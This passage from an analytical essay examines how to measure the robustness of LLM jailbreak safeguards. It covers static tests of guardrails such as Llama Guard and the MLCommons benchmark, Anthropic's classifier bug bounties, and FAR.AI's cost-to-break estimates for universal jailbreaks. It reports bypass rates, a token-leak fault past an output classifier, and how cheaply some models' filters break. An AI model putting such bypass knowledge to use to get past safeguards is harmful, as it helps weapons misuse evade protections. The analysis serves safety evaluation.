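The bias arises because attackers searched for the old filter's weaknesses and reused the ones they found, while nobody has done the same to the new one. The improved classifiers may well be stronger than the prototype, but to show this, the researchers would have had to let people attack the new classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the successor system, and their main measure of robustness was the number of serious bypasses per thousand queries from live attackers.

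### Unfamiliar attacks on other guardrails

Sharma and colleagues had trained their classifiers on many varied attacks. Filters trained on a narrower range can lose most of their recall when the form of an attack changes, even if no attacker is adapting to them.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, on 100 harmful prompts in plain language. They then rewrote each prompt with each of three published jailbreak methods. Llama Guard flagged 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three rewritten sets. With 100 prompts in each group, the sampling error is up to about 10 percentage points either way, far too little to explain the larger drops. The abstract compares the 12% with an accuracy of "up to 95%" reported for Llama Guard elsewhere, but the like-for-like baseline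 is 72%. The test covered only the guardrail, so a chatbot might have given no useful answer to some of the missed prompts.

Yang and colleagues then built a guardrail that detects unusual prompts and retrains on them. They updated it on ten kinds of attack in turn, using around 50 prompts of each kind, and it then caught all 50 held-out test prompts for each. This is encouraging for fast repair, but the test included only prompts that the novelty detector had already flagged, and they were of the same kind as those used for the update. The perfect score therefore applies to attacks that the update had made familiar, and doesn't indicate how the guardrail would handle an eleventh kind.

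Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the loss on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. His classifiers were probes, simple models that classify prompts from a language model's internal activity as it processes them. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 under the usual procedure, which draws test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. When he held out each dataset from training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the probe misranked 88 pairs in 1,000 instead of four. Across four language models, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

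One likely reason is that datasets have recognisable styles. Many of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier that can identify a prompt's source dataset can often label the prompt correctly without assessing the request. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He does not attribute the whole loss to such shortcuts, because removing the ones he had identified made almost no difference. Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either.

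The losses were also hard to predict. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset, while a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none of them. Llama Guard, which Fomin tested for comparison, flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks. Its recall on plain requests was 25 points higher than the 72% that Yang and colleagues found on theirs. Different versions of the guardrail may explain part of the gap, but it also shows how much static recall can vary between two sets of plain requests.

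In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three published detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make a model follow someone else's instructions. He set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of about 1% on one standard dataset, then kept it fixed while he changed the attacks. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the dataset. The detectors had scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them. Some test sets were small, one with only 60 attacks, but sampling error could not produce a range that wide.

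Unfamiliar attacks do not always reduce recall. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. Mean recall on the held-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives. All four families pursue the same narrow goal, so they may be more alike than their separate names suggest. Still, the result shows that recall does not fall by a fixed amount on unfamiliar attacks. The drop depends on how much the new attacks differ from the old ones, so evaluators have to measure it in each case.

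Fomin points out that testing on held-out datasets does not measure robustness to adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and reports success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers reported near-zero rates for most.

### The MLCommons resilience gap

The broadest comparison covers whole models, with no separate filter. MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the design. They sent 1,200 prompts from 12 categories of hazard to 39 models whose weights are public. They then rewrote every prompt with each of a fixed set of known jailbreak methods and sent the results to the same models. Their main measure is

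resilience gap = share of safe answers to the plain prompts − share of safe answers to the rewritten prompts.

The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, and from 79.90% to 56.38% for prompts about weapons of mass destruction. All 39 models scored lower. On the benchmark's five-step scale, 29 models dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept their grade.

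The size of the gap is less certain than these decimals suggest, because a language model judged the answers. On a labelled sample, the judge passed 17.1% of harmful answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as harmful. At those error rates, it would score a set of answers that was 81% safe as about 60% safe, the same as the reported result under attack. The same rates cannot hold for the plain prompts, because even a perfectly safe model would then have scored only about 70%, below the average that the benchmark recorded. The judge's error rates probably differ between the two sets of answers, which may account for some of the gap. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge's accuracy would be too low for a full release. In a follow-up from February 2026, MLCommons recommends checking a judge's errors separately for each family of attacks, which would help to show how much of the gap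 comes from the judge.

The average also hides large differences between jailbreak methods. The least effective method had a negligible effect overall, but nearly all the methods cut at least one model's score by more than 30 points. The benchmark weights all methods equally, so adding weak ones that an attacker would not use makes every model look more resilient. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

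### What static tests are good for

Defenders of static testing reasonably point out that it can be repeated. Two laboratories can run the same prompts on two filters and compare the results, or run them again next year. Nobody can exactly repeat a live attack exercise, because it depends on who takes part, how long they try and what they are paid. A company that has to demonstrate its safeguards to an outsider needs evidence the outsider can check, and MLCommons argues that informal collections of attacks are hard to reproduce and hard to defend before auditors and regulators.

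Static tests are particularly good at catching regressions, which are faults caused by a change to the system. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new classifier can look better overall while becoming much weaker against one type of jailbreak. If a replayed prompt that beat the old filter also beats the new one, the developer knows the repair has failed without needing a live attacker.

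Static tests also help developers choose between designs. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes on fixed sets of attacks, holding the false-positive rate constant, and found that larger ones were more robust. They also found that adding training examples on harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%. Running a bug bounty for every choice would have been impractical.

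Finally, a static test can rule out a weak filter. If a known technique gets past the filter with probability *q*, then an attacker who knows that technique succeeds with at least that probability. For a test set with several techniques,

attacker's chance of success ≥ the largest *q* of any technique in the set.

Yang and colleagues' three methods got past Llama Guard 50%, 80% and 88% of the time. The average is 73%, but someone who knows all three can start with the one that works 88% of the time, so 88% is a lower bound on that person's success rate. This is enough to conclude that Llama Guard alone would not stop them from getting prompts through to the model. A good static result is much weaker evidence than a poor one like this. If every technique in the set fails, the lower bound is close to zero, and an attacker who invents a new technique could still have any level of success.

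A static test makes filters comparable by giving them all the same attacks, but the filter with the better score can still be the first to break under attacks chosen for it. Scores also lose their meaning if developers train on the test attacks. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason, though this limits the outside checking that makes a static test attractive. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has instead compared safeguards by measuring the effort needed to break them.

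## What the bug bounties on classifier-guarded models found

Bug-bounty participants see what the filter blocks and can change their next attempt, so bounties come closer than any fixed test to measuring protection against adaptive attackers. Most of the published results are Anthropic's, and they cover a series of different systems, though writers often quote them as if they described one filter. Anthropic's 2026 summary for general readers comes close to doing this. It reports that jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4%, then adds that a bounty on "the system" turned up one universal jailbreak. The 4.4% comes from the automated test, and the universal jailbreak comes from a public challenge in February 2025. The better-known claim that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak is about an earlier prototype.

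Six systems account for nearly all the published counts.

| System | Model it guarded | Recorded effort | Jailbreaks that answered every target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Last-generation pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 4 |
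| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 0 at full detail |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | 0 |

### The prototype

Sharma and colleagues ran the first round with HackerOne, which organises bug bounties. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000.

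Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. The familiar "over 3,000 hours" corresponds to the bottom of that interval. The average is about 26 hours per active participant, though people may have overstated their hours.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, but nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report contained more than five answers. They found no universal jailbreak by either standard. The cut-off matters, though, because the same company's later rounds count an attack as high-risk if it gets answers to six of eight questions, or 75%, at the half-detail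 standard. At that cut-off, a report with answers to eight of the ten questions would pass, but one with seven would fall just short.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably blamed the deployment rather than the classifier, but an attacker can exploit either kind of failure. A recall test that checks only whether the classifier flags a text would not reveal such a fault.

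Participants found no universal jailbreak against the prototype, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Every system in the later rounds that Cunningham and colleagues describe refused less than 0.1% of production traffic.

### Two success rates from the same prototype

The prototype provides the clearest contrast between a low miss rate and a successful attack, because one group attacked one filter and the researchers used one grading standard throughout. In the replay test described earlier, about 16% of a sample of this bounty's prompts succeeded on a model without safety training and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers in place, a reduction of about 97%. An analyst who treated that reduction as a probability of detection would give the filter the top rating on Pandey and colleagues' scale.

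The same round looks quite different with other denominators:

| What counts as success, at the half-detail standard | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt gets an answer | not reported | 10% sample of prompts | 0.5% |
| A report answers the hardest question | 4 | 113 reports | 3.5% |
| A report answers the easiest question | more than 30 | 113 reports | over 26% |
| A report answers more than six questions | 9 | 113 reports | 8% |
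| A report answers all ten questions | 0 | 113 reports | 0% |

The first row counts every sampled prompt, including the many that people send while working out a method. The other rows count only the reports that participants chose to submit after searching. If the nine reports came from nine different people, about 5% of the active participants got more than six answers. The share of reports could be somewhat higher than 8%, because Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 reports as not applicable. If those are among the 113, the share is nine out of 85, or 11%.

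People who found a promising method probably reused it and did much better than 0.5% per prompt from then on, but the average is also consistent with every prompt having the same independent 0.5% chance of success. In that case, a participant would need about 200 prompts for each answer and 1,400 for seven answers, which fits into 26 hours at roughly one prompt a minute.

According to Sharma and colleagues, the strongest reports mainly exploited the grading. Some participants asked milder versions of the questions, and others collected points through very long answers, so many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest. This weakens the claim that nine people came close to a universal jailbreak. But it does not account for the contrast with the 0.5% figure, because that figure used the same half-detail rubric and any leniency would have raised it too.

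### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, arranged as levels, and an automatic grader decided whether each answer passed. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called a second entrant's jailbreak borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two entrants had used several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the four winners as teams and puts their total reward at $55,000.

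Anthropic reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The four winners were 1.2% of participants, or about 0.001% when divided by the number of chats. Neither figure is the chance that the filter misses a harmful prompt, since a winner had to pass eight levels and may have sent thousands of messages along the way.

A chart in Anthropic's post shows that 339 people passed the first level, the same number it gives for all participants, so the total seems to leave out people who never passed a level. If so, fewer than 1.2% of all entrants won. Still, at least 339 people got an answer that the grader accepted as harmful. That is a lot for a type of filter that had stopped 95% of attempts in an automated test, although the first level may have been easy.

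Grading errors had little effect on these results. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

The prototype was probably the stronger filter, given how much it refused, but the counts from the two rounds are weak evidence for this. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break per hour, the expected number in 4,720 hours would have been 4,720/3,700, or about 1.3, and the chance of finding none would have been *e*^−1.3, or about 28%.

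### The four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*

Cunningham and colleagues report four more rounds, each on a different system and with eight target questions. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these attacks per thousand red-teaming queries, the messages participants send while trying to break the system.

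The first system was the last-generation pair, with separate input and output classifiers like the ones in the earlier paper. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and four of these got the model to answer all eight questions. The exchange classifier yielded two in 226,000 queries, one of which got answers to all eight. The two-stage cascade, which added a first check that uses less compute, yielded five in 569,000. The production system, whose first check is a probe of the main model's internal activity, yielded one in 198,000.

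The first of these rounds appears to be the invitation-only bounty announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which also tested classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards for the launch of Claude Opus 4, stated that the bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company had identified remedies. The later, more informative figures show 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the last-generation pair.

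A prompt that draws out one harmful answer counts as a miss, but it adds to the discovery rate only if it belongs to an attack that works on at least six questions, so the discovery rate can be far lower than the miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe similar to the one in the production system on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, or 14 per thousand, compared with a discovery rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts for the whole production system. The systems and prompts differ, but most of the gap comes from what each figure counts.

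The denominator includes only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, because Cunningham and colleagues wanted to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the filter's behaviour partly determines which queries count.

### How uncertain the discovery rates are

The rates fall from 0.0187 per thousand queries for the oldest system to 0.0051 for the newest. But all four rates are based on small counts, so chance could explain much of the drop.

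The usual model for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate is the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of discoveries is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* discoveries is

*e*^−*λ* × *λ*ᵏ / *k*!.

For an observed count *k*, an exact 95% interval runs from the *λ* at which *k* or more discoveries would have a probability of 2.5% to the *λ* at which *k* or fewer would. For the single discovery in the production system, the interval is 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by 198 thousand queries gives the interval for the rate.

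| System | Discoveries | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

All four intervals contain 0.0124 discoveries per 1,000 queries, the combined rate for the four rounds (21 discoveries in 1,688,000 queries). The counts are therefore compatible with four equally strong systems.

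Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison of the systems is useful. The last-generation pair received 75% of the queries in its comparison with the exchange classifier and accounted for 13 of the 15 discoveries. If the two systems were equally strong, it would account for at least 13 about a quarter of the time. In the comparison with the production system, it accounted for 13 of 14 discoveries. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if those systems were equally strong.

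Pooling the three newer systems gives the strongest evidence of an improvement. They had eight discoveries in 993,000 queries, and a two-sided test of that count against the older system's gives a p-value of about 0.07. This suggests an improvement, which is also plausible because the exchange classifier was designed to close weaknesses that the researchers had already found in the older pair. The data barely support any ranking of the three newer systems. The production system had the lowest observed rate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but a system with the cascade's rate would yield at most one discovery in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time.

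The absence of a universal jailbreak in the production round is even weaker evidence. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions in 695,000 queries to the last-generation pair. If the production filter were no better than its predecessor, the round's 198,000 queries would be expected to yield about 1.1 such jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none would be 32%.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. The Poisson model treats discoveries as independent, but one skilled participant may find several, and people may build on what they learned in earlier rounds. The rounds also differed in more than the filter. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and stopped charging queries to their credits. Better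 information and higher rewards should help people find vulnerabilities, which would make the newer systems look weaker than they are. Free queries could make them look stronger by encouraging people to send many more messages per idea. The new reward structure could also make them look stronger, because it paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, even though an attack needs only six of eight to count as high-risk.

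### Discovery times

Cunningham and colleagues also asked participants how long each discovery took. The times are self-reported and are not all for the same kind of finding. For the last-generation pair, the four jailbreaks that answered every question took 27 hours on average, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the one in the production system took 30.

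These times do not show a steady improvement. The paper points out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, but a minimum depends heavily on how many discoveries there are. Suppose that discoveries against all four systems took 30 hours on average and followed an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. The expected minimum would be 30 hours divided by the number of discoveries:

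| Number of discoveries | Expected minimum time |
|---|---|
| 13 | 2.3 hours |
| 5 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 15 hours |
| 1 | 30 hours |

A system with one discovery would tend to have the longest minimum even if it were no harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that such measures depend on the amount of red-teaming, so they use the discovery rate as their main measure.

The 30 hours also covers only the successful participant's time. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours across the whole round, and most of that time led to no high-risk vulnerability. An equally skilled attacker might need about 30 hours, but a typical participant would probably need far longer.

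### Experts outside the bounty

Participants in the cascade's bounty sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that made the model answer every question as fully as an unrestricted model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

This is the most direct evidence of what a bounty can miss, because both groups attacked the same filter. The bounty was still useful. Its participants had found five high-risk vulnerabilities, each of which yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so the full results showed that the cascade could be broken. But someone who read only that no universal jailbreak had emerged would have underestimated what a capable attacker could do.

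The footnote gives no hours or query counts for the experts, so we can't tell how much harder they worked than the bounty's participants. It also covers only the cascade. The production system may resist the same experts, but its bounty, which had about a third as many queries as the cascade's, is weak evidence that it would.

### Reasons the bounties may overstate the risk

Participants got feedback that real attackers would lack, especially in the public challenge, where the grader checked their answers as they went. Anthropic points out that someone trying to make a weapon could test an answer only by following it, which is much slower and harder. This difference matters less for experts, who can judge the answers themselves.

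Because the grading was lenient, some of the counted successes would also have little value in practice. A half-detailed answer may leave out whatever a novice would most need, and the prototype's participants found ways to score well with answers that weren't especially useful.

Sharma and colleagues also told participants how the system worked. Outsiders might once have had to discover this themselves, but the company has since published papers describing the main designs. I would give this advantage little weight for any filter whose architecture is public, although the training data and exact settings remain private.

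The best argument that bounties overstate the risk is that they can leave out defenses used in deployment. During the public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged and did not use its normal methods for investigating people who repeatedly triggered them. Anthropic says that in deployment, slower and more accurate monitors review conversations afterward, and that it aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks. Someone who spends 30 to 100 hours searching for a jailbreak gives those monitors many chances to detect the account. However, a new jailbreak could still work until the classifiers are retrained, which could take days or weeks.

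### Reasons the bounties may understate the risk

The pay was modest for skilled work. The prototype programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and the public challenge paid about $15 per estimated hour. Most participants earned less than the average because the money went mainly to those who succeeded. Someone who expected to profit from a bypass, or an organisation with a team looking for one, could justify spending much more.

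Participants in the prototype round earned their money once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to improve an attack past that point. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. The later rounds added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the unrestricted model's detail, to correct this.

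Bounty participants also aren't a representative sample of the people who might attack a system. The company selected most of them, and even a large group of volunteers may not include someone with the right combination of scientific knowledge, jailbreaking experience and software. Selection could bias the results in either direction, since the average participant is surely more skilled than the average malicious user. But the risk from a reusable bypass depends mainly on the person best at finding one, and a bounty can't ensure that this person takes part.

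Finally, bounty results include only the jailbreaks that people report. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak can keep it secret or sell it elsewhere. Anthropic lists this among its reasons for having a bounty, because a reward might persuade people to report such jailbreaks instead.

The bounties probably overstate what a lone novice would achieve and understate what a well-funded group of experts could. They are also much better evidence that a weakness exists than that none does. A verified success proves that the filter has a hole and gives a rough idea of the effort needed to find it, if graders have checked that the answers are useful. A round without a success shows only that those participants did not find a hole with the time, tools and rewards they had. The experts' results on the cascade support this asymmetry, but they are a single case.

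### Later bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has run similar programmes for biological risks, beginning with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered the version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten questions with one jailbreaking prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the number of questions to five.

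In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The announcement reports no results from the earlier rounds. The higher reward might mean that few people had succeeded, or that the company now cares more about finding jailbreaks, but we can't tell without counts. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that jailbreaks remain outside the company's public safety bounty.

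Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn from these programmes. The GPT-5.5 rules put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological questions, has similar terms. Its participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed. Companies have good reasons to keep working jailbreaks private, but they could still publish the number of participants, queries and successes, as Cunningham and colleagues largely did. If they don't publish these figures, the public record may contain mostly favourable results.

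The bounties also define success differently. OpenAI requires a single prompt from a clean chat, which excludes attacks that need a long conversation or changes between questions. Some of those attacks could still count as high-risk under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one.

Anthropic's most recent published result is for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A less capable model answers any request the classifiers flag. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the same result.

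If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant hourly rate, 1,000 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 330 hours. This suggests that similar participants would not usually find one in a week or two of full-time work. But participants in the 2025 public challenge found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and a system as easy to break would have about a 76% chance of lasting 1,000 hours without one. The Fable 5 bounty was therefore too short to show that its filter was stronger than the one participants broke in February 2025.

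## Measuring the effort needed to break a filter

Cost to break is the time, money or number of queries that a given searcher needs to find a first working bypass. An analyst can compare it directly with an attacker's resources, which isn't possible with a recall figure such as 95%. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A filter that costs $100 to break would hardly delay such a person, while one that costs $1 million would probably keep them from finding a bypass on their own.

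The retry formula predicts that a filter with 95% recall takes 20 attempts to break on average, but only if attempts are independent and resemble the test set. Directly measuring how long an attacker's search takes requires neither assumption. It can also distinguish filters with the same recall, such as the patchy and leaky filters described earlier, because only the patchy one has a universal jailbreak to find.

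### Searches that find nothing

If a red-teamer stops after 40 hours without a bypass, we know only that this person would need more than 40 hours to find one. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping it makes the filter look too weak, and assuming the tester would never succeed makes it look too strong. Suppose two of five testers succeed, after 10 and 20 hours, and the other three give up after 40 hours each. The successful searches average 15 hours. But if discoveries come at a constant rate, the better estimate is total time divided by the number of discoveries, which is 150/2, or 75 hours. The bounty discovery times of 27 to 100 hours also leave out failed searches.

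When nobody succeeds, the division fails, but the results still limit how easy the filter can be to break. Setting the retry formula's chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for *p* gives

upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For example, if 1,500 attacks all fail, the success rate is probably no higher than 0.2%, so an attacker would need at least 500 attacks on average. If each attack cost $10 to test, the evaluator spent $15,000, and the average cost of breaking the filter is probably at least $5,000. This lower bound on cost is always about a third of what the evaluator spent, so a cheap search can't show that a filter is expensive to break.

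The bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If the average is exactly $5,000, someone who spends $500 has about a 10% chance of success. If ten people each spend $500 searching independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

### FAR.AI's July 2026 benchmark

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the effort needed to break four flagship models. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They tested every model against the same 1,500 combinations, of which 1,000 were generated at random and 500 were put together by hand by an experienced red-teamer.

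The target requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To limit spending, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They tried attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and tried those that again worked on at least half on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

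| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The counts understate the value of expertise because the expert wrote only half as many attacks. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks and 77% of expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert needed one or two attacks per success, compared with about 16 random attacks on Grok and 56 on Gemini. The dollar figures cover only random search, so they leave out the cost of the expert's time and experience.

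Random search still seems to be a good guide to where a model is weak. Across ten combinations of domain and model (Grok or Gemini), the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find new kinds.

The benchmark excludes adaptive attacks, which iterate against the target, so it is in effect a very large static test that also puts a price on attacks. Excluding them matters little for Grok 4.5, since an attacker who can learn from failures should need no more attempts than one who can't. It matters a great deal for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues note that iterative methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They left these methods for later versions because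 running them across the whole benchmark would have cost too much.

Even within the benchmark's own range of attacks, a test with no successes can miss many attacks that would work. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%. If the sample represented the full range evenly, up to 300,000 of 100 million combinations could be universal jailbreaks.

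The grading probably made all four models look somewhat stronger than they are. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was harmful and useful, and they missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified in a sample of 600 responses. They wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score only 67% and fail to qualify. The errors clearly aren't spread that evenly, because the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But they are a reason to be cautious about the benchmark's finding that none of the four flagships had a universal jailbreak in biology.

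### How Timm and colleagues estimate the cost

The $58 and $278 figures are simple averages: the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and may not care how many others exist. In Appendix B, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a budget-conscious attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. The calculation has five steps:

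1. Work out the average price of a query from the number of tokens it uses and the developer's charges.
2. Screen each attack on eight requests, and drop it unless at least four succeed.
3. Confirm the survivors on a larger sample. Timm and colleagues use 103 requests, from a standard calculation for telling an 85% success rate from a 75% one. The eight screening requests count towards the 103, so the average number of queries per attack is 8 + 95 × the share of attacks that pass the screen.
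4. Estimate each attack's probability of passing both stages, giving no credit to attacks that work half the time or less. The number of attacks in the pool divided by the sum of these probabilities is the average number the attacker has to try.
5. Multiply by a duplication factor, which is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they share more techniques.

Put together, this gives

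cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × duplication factor.

Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of attacks pass the screen, the probabilities for 1,000 attacks sum to 20, and the duplication factor is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 queries on average, and the attacker tries 50 of them. The cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or $35.

With the real data, the estimates run from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. An attacker who skipped the screen and tested every attack on all 103 requests would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, which is good evidence that it does not depend on their choices.

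The dollar amounts depend heavily on those choices. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives a simple average of $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the appendix estimates $206 for the same domain. FAR.AI also claims there that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report does not support this, since $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

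Two features of the formula are also debatable. First, the duplication factor raises the estimated effort when successful attacks resemble one another, but if an attacker draws at random from this pool, the average number of draws needed to find a success depends only on how many attacks work. The factor makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, who may lack the one technique that all the successes share. Second, raising the universality threshold from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated effort, because a stricter standard takes fewer requests to confirm, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find.

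For domains without a universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to replace the sum in step 4 with about 3, which keeps the cost finite. They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The bound is on average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. They also report the same $14,200 for all four models in biology, and for attackers with and without the screen, although by the formula it should vary with each model's prices and the number of queries per attack. It is safer to read the figure as "thousands of dollars by this kind of search" than as a precise minimum.

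### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

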